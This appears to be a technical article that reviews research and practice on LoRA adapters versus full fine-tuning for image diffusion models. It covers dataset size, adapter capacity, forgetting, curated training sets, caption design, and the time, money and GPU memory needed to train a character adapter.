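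They left preservation out of the ranking because no method was consistently better at it across the categories. They also tried three automatic measures of image quality and found them all unsuitable, so the ranking doesn't show which method makes better-looking pictures.

The choice of layers also affected the results. Adapters in the attention layers alone gave clearly worse likenesses, though the other scores improved. In one example, the model got a character's uniform wrong until the training also covered the feedforward layers, which process each position separately. Thinking Machines found a similar weakness in language models, where attention-only adapters at rank 256 did worse than feedforward-only adapters at rank 128 despite having almost the same number of weights.

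### From 250 to 16,000 examples

In *Generative Models*, Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023) found that larger datasets did not help full fine-tuning catch up with LoRA. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to take a photograph and output its surface normals, a map of the direction each visible surface faces. Their rank-8 LoRA adapters added 0.17% to the number of weights. They also tried a linear probe, which leaves the network unchanged and trains only a simple readout of its internal values. The table gives the average error in degrees.

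| Training examples | Linear probe | Full fine-tune | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 29.1 | 34.4 | 27.7 |
| 1,000 | 28.5 | 25.2 | 22.2 |
| 4,000 | 28.5 | 28.0 | 20.3 |
| 16,000 | 28.2 | 27.4 | 21.3 |

LoRA performed best at every dataset size. Full fine-tuning did worse than even the linear probe with 250 examples, and its error rose from 25.2 to 28.0 degrees when the dataset grew from 1,000 examples to 4,000. Poorly chosen training settings are a more likely cause than any limit of full fine-tuning itself. The result with 250 examples suggests overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of its few examples instead of the general task, but overfitting should ease as the data grows.

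Du and colleagues also repeated the adapter training on a U-Net with random weights, and it failed. The successful adapters must therefore have relied on what the base model had learned about surfaces while training to generate images. A small change can be enough when the base model has already learned most of what the task requires.

Lv, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Modal Interaction in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, tried LoRA and full fine-tuning on a version of FLUX.1 whose attention layers they had altered to give the prompt more influence. The change caused faults such as bowls floating in the air, so they trained the model on 10,000 captioned pictures to remove them. Full fine-tuning removed the faults no better than LoRA and was very sensitive to the learning rate. When the rate was too high, pictures were blurry or looked like oil paintings, and when it was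 too low, the model barely learned. The paper gives no scores for these full fine-tunes.

Their task also required little new learning. When they trained an adapter on the same pictures without altering the attention layers, its score for getting colours right rose only from 0.798 to 0.805, and its score for placing objects fell from 0.193 to 0.187. Training on this dataset hardly changed the model, so the results are weak evidence about the limits of either method.

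### Larger datasets in language models

These image experiments used between four and 16,000 training examples. bigASP, the full fine-tune of SDXL, used 13 million pictures, about 800 times as many as the largest experiment. LoRA should work best on small datasets, because an adapter has enough capacity to learn what they contain. The experiments therefore support using LoRA for subjects, styles and narrow tasks, but they don't show whether an adapter could replace a full fine-tune on millions of pictures.

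The best evidence on large datasets comes from language models. Like image diffusion models, they consist mostly of large weight matrices, and LoRA changes them in the same way. But language models learn to predict text, so their results are only a guide to what image models would do.

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama 2, a model with seven billion weights, on programming and mathematics, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. One set of runs used up to 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw code or mathematical web pages. Another used much smaller sets of questions and answers. Scores are the share of test problems solved, and all LoRA results are for rank 256, the highest tested.

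| Training data | Best LoRA score | Best full fine-tuning score |
|---|---|---|
| Code, up to 20 billion tokens | 0.224 | 0.263 |
| Mathematics, up to 20 billion tokens | 0.203 | 0.293 |
| Code questions and answers, 73 million tokens | 0.498 | 0.497 |
| Mathematics questions and answers, 103 million tokens | 0.634 | 0.642 |

LoRA matched or nearly matched full fine-tuning on the small datasets but fell behind on the large ones, and the gap grew with the amount of data. Full fine-tuning needed four billion tokens of code to reach a score of 0.218, while LoRA needed 20 billion to reach 0.224. A LoRA step takes at least two thirds of the computing of a full step, so LoRA used more than three times as much computing to reach about the same score. On large datasets, LoRA can therefore take more computing in total even though each step takes less.

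Low ranks did worse on the small datasets too. After four passes through the data, LoRA scored 0.358 on the code questions at rank 16 and 0.417 at rank 64.

Thinking Machines tested ranks from 1 to 512 on newer language models and reached a more favourable conclusion about LoRA. High-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning on datasets of instructions and worked-out reasoning. Lower-rank adapters kept pace at first, then slowed down, sooner at lower ranks. Like Biderman and colleagues, Thinking Machines also found that LoRA falls behind on very large datasets. Their disagreement about smaller datasets may come partly from what they measured, since Thinking Machines tracked how well the model predicted text, whereas Biderman and colleagues counted solved problems.

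Thinking Machines also found that, with 10,000 examples, large batches (many examples per training step) worsened LoRA's results more than those of full fine-tuning. Raising the rank did not fix this. The company suspects that two multiplied matrices, A and B, are harder to train than one ordinary matrix. This could matter for large image runs, which often use big batches to train on many cards at once. But both methods gave their best results with small batches, so the problem would have little effect on someone training on a single card.

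### When a low rank should become a limit

An adapter should fall behind full fine-tuning once the training data contains more new information than the adapter's weights can store. For a rough estimate of when this happens, Thinking Machines cite earlier research which found that language models can store about two bits per weight. They add that a model needs at most about one bit per token to memorise ordinary text.

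By these figures, a rank-256 adapter on all the layers of the Llama model, with about 640 million weights, can hold about 1.3 billion bits. The questions and answers contain at most about 100 million bits, and LoRA did well on them. The 20 billion tokens of code contain up to 20 billion bits, about 16 times what the adapter can hold, and LoRA did badly on them. The results of adapters of different ranks began to differ clearly after about one billion tokens.

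The estimate works less well at low ranks, since enough storage does not guarantee that training will use it well. A rank-64 adapter can store 320 million bits, more than four times what the code questions contain, yet it scored well below full fine-tuning.

There is no comparable rule for how much new information a captioned picture gives an image model, but the space available to store it is easier to calculate. The table shows the storage in three sets of FLUX.1 weights, at two bits per weight, divided by the number of pictures in the dataset.

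| Weights trained | 20 pictures | 10,000 pictures | 13 million pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-4 adapter (4.7 million) | 467,000 bits each | 930 bits each | 0.7 bits each |
| Rank-128 adapter (360 million) | 36 million | 72,000 | 55 |
| Whole network (11.9 billion) | 1.2 billion | 2.4 million | 1,800 |

Even the rank-4 adapter has 58 kilobytes of storage per picture when it is trained on 20 pictures, about the size of a small compressed photograph. With 13 million pictures, it has less than one bit for each, so it could not record anything specific about most of them, though it could still learn what they have in common.

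The number of pictures is therefore a poor guide by itself. A million pictures in one style may add little that the first thousand didn't, but a million pictures of 20,000 named characters contain new facts about each character. By this reasoning, a low rank should limit a model sooner when it has to learn many separate things than when it has to learn one thing thoroughly.

A large change in a model's behaviour can require little information. In reinforcement learning, a model tries answers and receives a score for each. Thinking Machines estimate that each attempt provides about one bit, so 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each provide about 320,000 bits. On their model, a rank-1 adapter with three million weights learned as well as full fine-tuning.

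The rank that a trainer chooses is also only an upper limit on the rank that the adapter uses. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, measured the difference in language models. Any change to a matrix is a sum of rank-1 pieces with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on. If pᵢ is the share of piece *i* in the total strength, the effective rank is

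erank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four pieces of equal strength give an effective rank of 4. If one piece has 70% of the strength and the other three have 10% each, the effective rank is about 2.6.

Sawada and Goyal found an effective rank of 361 in adapters with a nominal rank of 896. The adapted matrices cannot have a rank above 896, so LoRA placed no limit on the change to them, but training still concentrated that change in fewer directions. Adapters with a higher nominal rank used a smaller share of it, so doubling an adapter's rank should give less than twice the useful capacity.

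Yeh and colleagues' comparison also shows that a higher rank does not guarantee better likenesses. LoHa can reach a higher rank than LoRA with the same number of weights, but it produced worse likenesses. They conjecture that large or unusual image datasets need a high rank. The language results fit this conjecture, but their own experiment was too small to test it.

### Forgetting

Language models usually forget more after full fine-tuning than after LoRA, as one would expect, since full fine-tuning can alter any weight that the base model relies on. Biderman and colleagues tested their trained models on common sense and school-level science. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the average score was 0.545 for full fine-tuning and 0.617 for LoRA. After training on mathematics data, which consists largely of English sentences, the scores were almost equal, at 0.613 and 0.616.

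LoRA might forget less because it learns less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) reports results that fit this explanation. Pandey trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on four tasks in a row and measured how much accuracy on the earlier tasks fell. Accuracy fell by an average of 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. But full fine-tuning still ended with a higher average accuracy, at 64.5% against 59.5%.

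Adding the accuracy each method lost through forgetting to its final accuracy gives its accuracy right after training on each task. If the final figures average all four tasks, that accuracy was about 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for LoRA, so LoRA had much less accuracy to lose. Both methods used the same learning rate, which was probably too low for LoRA if the tenfold rule applies.

Pandey also froze different shares of the network without using LoRA. Forgetting dropped sharply once more than about 95% of the weights were frozen, and training only the final layer protected earlier tasks about as well as LoRA did. The protection seems to come from freezing most of the weights rather than from the low rank of the change.

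Learning less only partly explains why LoRA forgets less. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) compared language models that fitted the new task equally well, and LoRA still forgot less. They also found that the two methods change the weight matrices in structurally different ways. LoRA can add strong directions, which they call intruder dimensions, that have no close match in the base model's matrix. In their experiments, high learning rates produced many of these directions, and LoRA then forgot more than full fine-tuning.

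Sawada and Goyal also found results that go against the usual pattern. They trained one type of matrix in a small language model, both with LoRA at the maximum rank and by changing the weights directly. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. LoRA's perplexity was 4.77 on the new material, against 5.64 for the direct method, and 19.6 on encyclopedia text, against 16.6. LoRA therefore learned more and forgot more in this test, although the direct method was run only once. Intruder dimensions can't explain the difference, because both methods put most of their change into those dimensions.

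Sawada and Goyal improved LoRA on both measures, to 4.53 and 14.7, by adding a loss term that rewards a higher effective rank. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025), Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues reduced forgetting by penalising changes to the adapter weights that matter most for the base model's earlier abilities. In *Least but not Last* (2026), full fine-tuning forgot less than plain LoRA in one comparison (5.30 against 6.62) and more in another (2.69 against 0.43). In the first comparison, adapters that started from selected components of the base weights forgot less than either, at 2.09. Forgetting depends on how an adapter is trained as well as on the choice of LoRA.

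There is less evidence for image models. Yeh and colleagues found that no method was consistently best at preserving the base model. In Park and colleagues' tests, the fully fine-tuned version of FLUX.1 followed prompts less well than the LoRA version, which could be a sign of forgetting, but the fully fine-tuned version of SANA followed them slightly better. Neither experiment measured how well the models could still draw things unrelated to the training pictures.

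An adapter user can undo any forgetting by switching the adapter off, but someone who downloads a full fine-tune needs a separate copy of the base model to get the lost abilities back.

### Turning a full fine-tune into an adapter

A full fine-tune can also be the starting point for an adapter. The extraction program subtracts each matrix of the base model from the matching matrix of the full fine-tune, which leaves the change ΔW. It then splits this change into rank-1 pieces, from strongest to weakest:

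ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Here each u and v is a vector of length 1, and σ is the strength of the piece. Keeping the first *r* pieces gives an adapter of rank *r*, and no other matrix of that rank is closer to ΔW in total squared error. For FLUX.1, this could shrink a 24 GB checkpoint to a rank-128 adapter of about 0.7 GB.

This loses less when the strengths fall off quickly. Biderman and colleagues split up the changes from their full fine-tunes in this way and found that the ranks were 10 to 100 times those of typical LoRA adapters and grew during training. If image models behave similarly, a small adapter should reproduce the changes from a short DreamBooth run much better than those from a long run on millions of pictures.

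The size of the error in an extracted adapter's weights may not match the size of the error in its pictures. Squared error treats all weights as equally important, but some of the discarded pieces may have little visible effect and others a large one. The direct check is to generate pictures from the same prompts and random seeds with the full fine-tune and with extracted adapters of several ranks.

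Extracting a LoRA from a full fine-tune saves storage and makes the fine-tune easier to combine with other models, but it doesn't reduce training costs, because someone has to pay for the full fine-tune first.

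## Experiments on the number, quality and captioning of training images

Comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning usually keep the training images fixed. Other experiments vary the images or their captions, and they show that a few thousand well-chosen pictures can improve the look of everything a model generates. Teaching a model thousands of new characters or objects takes much more data, because each one needs its own examples.

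### Two thousand pictures chosen by hand

Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Emu*, describe how Meta built an image model of that name. They first trained a U-Net with 2.8 billion weights on 1.1 billion captioned pictures. They then continued training on only 2,000 pictures, which they selected from billions in four steps:

1. Automatic filters removed offensive pictures, pictures covered in text, pictures with low aesthetic scores and pictures that didn't match their captions. A few hundred million remained.
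2. More filters, for size, subject and signals such as the number of likes, cut these to 200,000.
3. Annotators with general training threw out the mediocre ones and kept 20,000.
4. Annotators who knew the principles of photography kept the best 2,000, judging composition, lighting, colour and background.

The team wrote the captions for these pictures by hand.

Annotators compared the look of pictures made before and after this tuning, without knowing the prompts. On 1,600 standard test prompts, they preferred the tuned model's picture 82.9% of the time and the original's 15.4%. On 2,100 prompts modelled on what users type, they preferred the tuned model's 91.2% of the time and the original's 7.9%. The tuned model also followed the prompt better in 36.7% of comparisons on the first set, against 21.0% for the original, and in 47.9% against 18.5% on the second. The rest were ties. Dai and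 colleagues suspect that the handwritten captions made the model follow prompts better, since the captions in the original training data were often poor.

They also tuned the model on random subsets of the 2,000 pictures and compared each version with SDXL.

| Pictures used for tuning | Preferred over SDXL for looks |
|---|---|
| None | 24.8% |
| 100 | 60.3% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 2,000 | 67.0% |

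The first 100 pictures added 35.5 percentage points and the next 1,900 added 6.7. Dai and colleagues argue that a well-trained model can already draw beautiful pictures but often draws plain ones, and that tuning restricts it to the better pictures in its range. This would explain the large early gain, since a model can't learn to draw portraits, food and landscapes from a hundred pictures.

Training on a small dataset can still take many steps. Emu's tuning took up to 15,000 steps of 64 pictures, or 960,000 samples, so the model may have processed each picture 480 times. The team stopped there, although the loss was still falling, because longer training reduced the range of things the model could draw.

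### Selection with a diffusion model

Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues at the Russian company Yandex automated most of the selection in *Alchemist* (2025). They started with about 10 billion images from the web. Filters for explicit content, resolution, watermarks, blur and similar faults left about one billion. Removing near-duplicates and applying a stricter quality score left 300 million.

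In the final step, the team used an existing image model to score the pictures. The program adds some noise to a picture, runs the model on it with a fixed list of words, including "aesthetic", "complex", "blurry" and "low quality", and records how strongly each cross-attention layer responds to each word. To decide which responses to count, the team scored 1,000 pictures by hand, split them into a better and a worse group, and found the combinations of layer and word that best separated the two. A picture's score is the sum of its responses for those combinations. The 3,350 highest-scoring pictures became the Alchemist dataset, and a captioning model wrote new captions for them.

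Startsev and colleagues then fully fine-tuned five models on the dataset. Three annotators compared the tuned models' images with those of the original models on 500 prompts. The table shows how often the tuned model won, so 50% means no difference.

| Model | Looks | Richness of the scene | Match to prompt | Freedom from defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 64% | 78% | 53% | 47% |
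| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 69% | 81% | 57% | 56% |
| SDXL | 61% | 78% | 52% | 51% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 57% | 67% | 51% | 50% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 62% | 72% | 49% | 41% |

The annotators saw little change in prompt-following, partly because the team chose, where possible, the version of each model with the best looks and richest scenes among those with no significant decline elsewhere. SDXL's CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well images match their prompts, fell slightly from 0.293 to 0.286. The clearest loss was in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which produced more visible defects. The team suggests that newer models have already had similar tuning, and that richer scenes leave more room for mistakes.

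When Startsev and colleagues lowered the selection threshold to get sets of about 7,000 and 19,000 pictures, the results were mostly worse. All five models produced better-looking images when fine-tuned on the original 3,350 pictures than on the 19,000, with win rates of 60% to 75%. The added pictures had lower scores, so this doesn't show that more data is harmful. In Emu's test, where the subsets were of equal quality, more pictures helped a little.

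Poor selection can also damage prompt-following. Startsev and colleagues built another dataset of the same size, selecting images with ordinary quality and complexity scores instead of the diffusion model. Annotators judged that the Alchemist versions matched the prompt better in 78% to 94% of comparisons. The team blames strict thresholds that narrowed the range of subjects, and overly complex pictures.

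Alchemist has also worked outside Yandex. Photoroom, a photo-editing company, trained its image model PRX on the dataset for 20,000 steps. Its experiment log, *Training Design for Text-to-Image Models* (2026), reports better composition and richer scenes with no clear loss of generality, judged from sample pictures without scores.

### Changing appearance and adding knowledge

Dai and colleagues distinguish a knowledge stage of training from a quality stage. Adding knowledge means teaching a model something it lacks, such as which face, hair and uniform go with a character's name, while the quality stage changes how often the model uses abilities it already has. Dai and colleagues warn that objects the model didn't learn properly in the knowledge stage may still come out badly after quality tuning.

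A model cannot learn what a particular character looks like from attractive photographs of other things. Yeh and colleagues used 45 to 200 pictures per character, so 5,000 characters would need 225,000 to one million at that rate. They used 4 to 12 pictures per toy, so 5,000 toys would need 20,000 to 60,000. These are rough figures, since characters who share a style or a uniform may need fewer pictures each.

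*How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) defines the imitation threshold as the smallest number of training pictures of a person or style from which a model can produce a recognisable imitation. Measuring it directly would be too expensive because it would require training many models with different numbers of pictures. The paper instead counts how often people and styles occur in existing training data and scores how well the models imitate them. These thresholds apply to training on huge mixed datasets. A DreamBooth run can work with four photographs because it repeats them hundreds of times and the model has little else to learn.

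Training a model on many classes together also causes interference between them. When Yeh and colleagues asked their models for a castle, some pictures contained waterfalls and sculptures from other classes in the training set. The words "forest" or "peacock" in the prompts seemed to trigger this. Full fine-tuning and LoHa produced less interference than LoRA.

Unfamiliar material may also need longer training. Yeh and colleagues found that longer training slightly improved prompt-following for anime characters instead of weakening it. They suspect that Stable Diffusion 1.5, which draws anime badly, had to learn the style before it could put the characters in new situations.

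A model can learn more from the same pictures if their captions are better. *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) found that larger training sets improved models, and so did generating five extra captions per picture. The new captions named more of the things in each picture, which gave the model more image-noun pairs to learn from.

### Short, long and mixed captions

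The captions in large datasets often come from alt text, the description that a web page attaches to an image. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind OpenAI's DALL·E 3, includes a photograph of a bathtub whose alt text only advertises a plumbing shop.

"Improving Image Generation with Better Captions", the DALL·E 3 paper, compares original captions with short and long ones written by a captioning model. The short captions name the main subject, and the long ones also describe the background, colours, style and any visible text. OpenAI trained three identical image models on the same pictures, for about one billion samples each. One used only the original captions, one used 95% short synthetic captions, and one used 95% long ones. With the original captions as prompts, both models trained on synthetic captions produced images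 that matched the text slightly better than the first model's. The difference was much larger with long synthetic captions as prompts. In a separate test of the proportion of synthetic captions, 95% did better than 80% or 90%, and DALL·E 3 used 95%.

A model trained this way works best with long prompts, which people seldom type, so Betker and colleagues had GPT-4 expand short prompts before generation. Later work found that synthetic captions had drawbacks. Betker and colleagues had concluded that there were none, but their CLIP score measured only how well pictures matched the text.

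In the most careful recent test, *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025) continued training Stable Diffusion 1.1 on one million pictures for four passes, always in the same order, and changed only the captions between versions. They generated over 40,000 pictures with each version, using prompts of four lengths, and rated the pictures with automatic scorers.

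Long, accurate captions gave much better prompt-following than the original web captions, but the web captions gave the best-looking pictures. The model trained on long captions did especially badly on very short prompts, often producing plain grey backgrounds and little variety. Its training captions had described everything, so training never required it to fill in an unmentioned background. Captions of random length solved most of these problems, giving the best prompt-following overall and recovering much of the lost beauty and variety. Writing captions from the viewpoint of different invented characters, such as a photographer or a biologist, made prompt-following much worse.

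Captions also affected the share of men in generated pictures. Brack and colleagues generated pictures of people in 150 occupations, using models trained on the same pictures with different captions. Training with long or mixed captions moved the share of men close to that in the training pictures. Web captions, which mention men less often, moved it less.

The PRX experiments favour long captions more strongly. Photoroom trained the model from scratch on one million pictures, once with long captions and once with one-line captions. FID, a measure of how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, was 18.2 with long captions and 36.8 with short ones. Stable Diffusion 1.1 had already learned the basics from short captions before Brack and colleagues began, which may be why short captions did less harm there. Photoroom also suggests finishing training with a mixture of long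 and short captions, so that short prompts work.

Length is only a rough guide to a caption's value. *Precision or Recall?* (2024) found that accuracy matters more than completeness for matching pictures to text. *Harnessing Caption Detailness for Data-Efficient Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) selected a fifth of the data by measuring how much of the picture each caption covers and in how much detail. Training on that fifth gave better results than training on all the data or selecting by length. *i1* (2026) compared captions from five captioning models and found that the choice of captioning model substantially affected the image model.

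Current practice has moved towards mixing captions of different lengths. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes writing a short, a medium and a long caption for each picture and choosing among them with equal probability.

None of these experiments compares tags with sentences while keeping everything else equal. Some developers now combine the two. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) gives a captioning model the tags from an anime image board and instructs it to work them into ordinary prose. *Lens* includes instructions for rewriting a user's list of tags as sentences before generation. Both treat the tags as a reliable list of facts but give the image model sentences.

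### What to leave out of a caption

Trainers leave a new subject's own features out of its captions so that the weights change to learn them. The training loss changes the weights only where the model's prediction is wrong, and caption words that the model already associates with those features improve the prediction.

Suppose a trainer has five photographs of a red backpack on a wooden floor, with [V] as the trigger word:

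- With "[V] backpack", nothing in the caption accounts for the red or the floor. Training attaches both to [V], and the floor may turn up in later pictures.
- With "[V] red backpack on a wooden floor", the word "red" already accounts for the colour. [V] has little reason to carry it, and a later prompt without "red" may give a backpack of another colour.
- With "[V] backpack on a wooden floor", the caption accounts for the floor, and the colour goes to [V].

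*CLASP* (2026), a method that uses a second network to produce LoRA adapters, tested this directly. When the captions named the colour of a red backpack, a plain prompt produced a grey one. Removing such words raised the average DINO likeness score for ten subjects from 0.601 to 0.620. Only a backpack and a toy duck improved, because they were the only subjects whose captions had all named such a feature. Their average gain was therefore about 0.1, five times the average for all ten.

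Yeh and colleagues compared three kinds of caption on a larger set of subjects, using LoRA, LoHa, LoKr and full fine-tuning. The first was a bare phrase such as "a photo of [V]". The second added every tag from an automatic tagger. The third, their usual method, left out the subject's own tags.

The bare phrase gave better likenesses, but the models responded poorly to new prompts and mostly preserved less of the base model's style. Using every tag had the opposite effect. One character lost her hairstyle and uniform because those features were attached to their own tags. A sculpture disappeared completely. Its training captions always included "Christmas tree", and the model seems to have linked the sculpture to that tag and the trigger word to the background. The usual method gave a compromise between likeness and control, but its pictures were less varied than those from either alternative.

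*Selectively Informative Description can Reduce Undesired Embedding Entanglements in Text-to-Image Personalization* (2024) added descriptions of unwanted objects to DreamBooth captions, which greatly reduced how often the model associated those objects with the trigger word. *Stencil* (2025) found that when a U-Net was fine-tuned on a few reference pictures, detailed captions led to more varied pictures and less overfitting than brief ones.

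### Curated data and the cost gap

The evidence that a few thousand pictures can improve the general look of a model's images comes from full fine-tunes. Startsev and colleagues changed every weight, and Dai and colleagues mention no adapter. The large caption experiments also trained whole models. Adapters were used mainly in tests on individual subjects, where Yeh and colleagues found that captions had broadly the same effects with adapters as with full fine-tuning. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) is an exception, as it used rank-16 adapters to show that captions with a consistent structure work better than shuffled ones.

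Full fine-tuning to change the appearance of images takes much less compute with a small curated set. Startsev and colleagues needed 12 A100 GPU-hours to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 this way, 80 for SDXL and 576 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The SDXL run processed 800,000 samples, compared with 150 million for bigASP. At the same speed, 150 million samples would take 15,000 GPU-hours.

The 80 hours cover only the final run. The team tried three learning rates for SDXL and up to 20,000 steps. Even one full-length run per learning rate would take 480 GPU-hours.

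An adapter trained on the same 800,000 samples should need 53 to 60 GPU-hours, a modest saving based on the earlier estimate that LoRA takes two thirds to three quarters of the computing. LoRA still needs much less memory than full fine-tuning, and the SDXL run used eight cards with 80 GB each. An adapter for a single subject is also far cheaper to train, since 8,000 samples would take less than one GPU-hour at this speed.

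Selecting the pictures can take more computing than training on them. Scoring 300 million pictures takes 300 million forward passes, about as much computing as training on 100 million samples if the scoring model is as large as the one being trained. That is 125 times the computing used in the SDXL run. Yandex has published the finished dataset, so others can skip this step if they want the look that Yandex selected for.

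An adapter could probably have achieved the same improvement, though neither Yandex nor Meta tested this. If tuning mostly makes a model more likely to produce pictures it could already generate, the change should contain little new information. By the earlier storage estimate, a rank-128 adapter for FLUX.1 would have about 27 kilobytes for each of Alchemist's 3,350 pictures. A small curated set would then make full fine-tuning affordable for a kind of change that an adapter could probably make too.

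## What training a LoRA adapter costs in practice

Training an adapter for the red-haired girl of the captioning example takes little computing once someone has a folder full of drawings of her. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study of adapters that imitate real people, puts the minimum at 20 images, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory and about 15 minutes. That time can only refer to the training run, because choosing the pictures, correcting their captions and judging the results take a person several hours.

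### Preparing 25 pictures

The first step is to pick 20 to 30 drawings. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 Klein Training* recommends pictures of at least 1,024 pixels, of consistent quality and without visible faults. They should vary in pose, angle and lighting, and include both close-ups and full scenes. They should not repeat the same background, because the model could learn to associate it with the trigger word. A program can sort out small or blurred files, but someone who knows the character has to check for mistakes by individual artists, such as drawing her in the wrong coat.

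Cropping and captioning are partly automatic. *Krea 2 Character LoRA*, an enthusiast's 2026 recipe, includes a tool that cuts square frames out of videos and another for editing each picture's caption file. Civitai, the model-sharing site, offers automatic labelling in its training tool, with a daily quota, according to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes*. The software takes minutes at most to process 25 pictures. The person training the adapter then reads every caption, corrects mistakes and deletes mentions of features that the adapter should learn as part of the character.

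### Training and choosing a version

Black Forest Labs suggests 1,500 to 3,000 training steps for a character. RunComfy, which sells cloud computing for this kind of training, suggests 2,000 to 3,000 steps for 20 to 50 pictures in its guide *LoRA Training with Ostris AI Toolkit for Diffusion Models*. At one picture per step, a 2,000-step run on 25 drawings uses each drawing 80 times. Black Forest Labs advises quick tests at 512 pixels before a final run at 1,024 or more.

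An earlier version of an adapter is sometimes better than the last, so training programs save several along the way. Civitai's trainer saves one every 200 steps by default, or ten in a normal run, and can generate sample pictures from each. Early versions may barely resemble the girl, while late ones may reproduce the poses and backgrounds of the training drawings. To choose a version, a person has to compare pictures made from new prompts, such as the girl indoors without her raincoat.

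If every version of a FLUX.1 adapter is too weak, Civitai recommends training for longer, with the learning rate kept between 0.0001 and 0.0003. If the adapter copies the training pictures, it recommends fewer steps or a rank of 8 to 12 instead of the default 16. Either change means paying for another run. bitgamma, who trained adapters on their own photographic style, warns in *Training Klein 9B/4B LoRAs with Musubi-Tuner on AMD Strix Halo* that good settings have to be found by experiment.

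Publishing an adapter is quick. The file is usually 10 to 200 MB, according to Black Forest Labs, and Hugging Face's training program can upload it automatically. The maker still has to choose some example pictures and write a page that names the base model and trigger word.

The table puts rough figures on one attempt with FLUX.1. The times for the person are assumptions, because the guides give only training times.

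| Step | Person's time | Computer's time | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose 25 pictures | 60 minutes | none | none |
| Crop and clean them | 50 minutes | a few minutes | none |
| Caption them | 50 minutes | a few minutes | none |
| Train for 2,000 steps | 10 minutes to set up | 10 minutes to 3 hours | $0.20 to $2 |
| Compare ten versions | 30 minutes | a few minutes | up to $0.50 |
| Publish | 20 minutes | a few minutes | none |

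That is 3 hours and 40 minutes of human work if the first attempt succeeds.

### Which card for which base model

The next table compares the size of each network's weights with the memory recommended for training an adapter. The recommendations for the two small FLUX.2 models, called Klein, come from their developer, Black Forest Labs. The others come from RunComfy, which benefits if readers decide that their own cards have too little memory.

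| Base model | Weights at 16 bits | Recommended VRAM |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 5.2 GB | 12–16 GB |
| FLUX.2 Klein, 4 billion weights | 8 GB | 12 GB |
| Z-Image Turbo | 12 GB | 16–24 GB |
| FLUX.2 Klein, 9 billion weights | 18 GB | 22 GB |
| FLUX.1 | 24 GB | at least 24 GB, preferably 48 GB |
| Qwen-Image | 40 GB | 24–32 GB |
| FLUX.2, large version | 64 GB | at least 24 GB, preferably 48 GB |

From FLUX.1 downwards, the smaller recommended cards can't hold both the 16-bit weights and the rest of the training data, so these figures assume a compressed base model, such as the 4-bit one described earlier. I am wary of the 24 GB minimum for the large FLUX.2.

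RunComfy lists FLUX.2 [dev] in the same row as FLUX.1, although it has nearly three times as many weights. Even at 4 bits, the weights take up 16 GB, which leaves 8 GB of a 24 GB card for everything else.

Other large models need more memory than a gaming card has, even when compressed. Hugging Face found that compressing the base model to 4 bits cut the peak memory for training an adapter on HiDream, another open image model, from about 60 GB to 37 GB, with little or no loss of quality. RunComfy says the editing version of Qwen-Image needs 27 to 28.5 GB for 1,024-pixel images, slightly more than a 24 GB card has.

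Some enthusiasts manage with less. One, who wrote the Krea 2 recipe, did a test run on a 12 GB RTX 3060 in a computer with 48 GB of system memory, even though Krea 2 is slightly larger than FLUX.1. By contrast, NVIDIA has a guide to training FLUX.1 adapters on its DGX Spark, which has 128 GB of memory. The guide presents being able to keep the text encoders and autoencoder loaded as a benefit, but Hugging Face avoided the need to do so by running them once in advance. NVIDIA sells the DGX Spark, and its guide isn't evidence that the job requires one.

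### FLUX.1 in 9 GB

Hugging Face's Mucha run, whose memory use and speed are given above, is the best-documented cheap example of LoRA training on a large model. It saved memory by training a rank-4 adapter on only the attention layers, using 8-bit AdamW, and recomputing activations instead of storing them. The learning rate was 0.0001.

There is less evidence on quality. Hugging Face shows images for three prompts (a woman among lilies, a puppy in a pond and an ornate fox), each generated with and without the adapter, and judges that the adapter captured Mucha's decorative style. It gives no scores and doesn't compare the adapter with one of higher rank. An ornamental style is also an easy test, because viewers notice small errors in a face much sooner than in a border of leaves.

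In the same report, a 700-step run on an H100, a data-centre card, took about 20 minutes and used 36.57 GB of memory with 8-bit arithmetic. The RTX 4090 run took 41 minutes, but the listed commands combine gradients from four pictures per step on the RTX 4090 and use one on the H100. The H100 run therefore processed a quarter of the pictures in half the time. The number of pictures processed is a better basis for comparing reports than the number of steps, because the amount of work in a step can vary.

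### Several hundred pictures on a workstation card

Training an adapter can also take most of a day. Xiong and Yuan (2026) adapted FLUX.1 to six visual domains in *The Quadratic Geometry of Flow Matching*, with 100 to several hundred pictures for each. They used rank-32 DoRA, a LoRA variant that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. Each step processed eight pictures at 1,280 × 1,280 pixels on an RTX PRO 6000 workstation card with 96 GB of memory.

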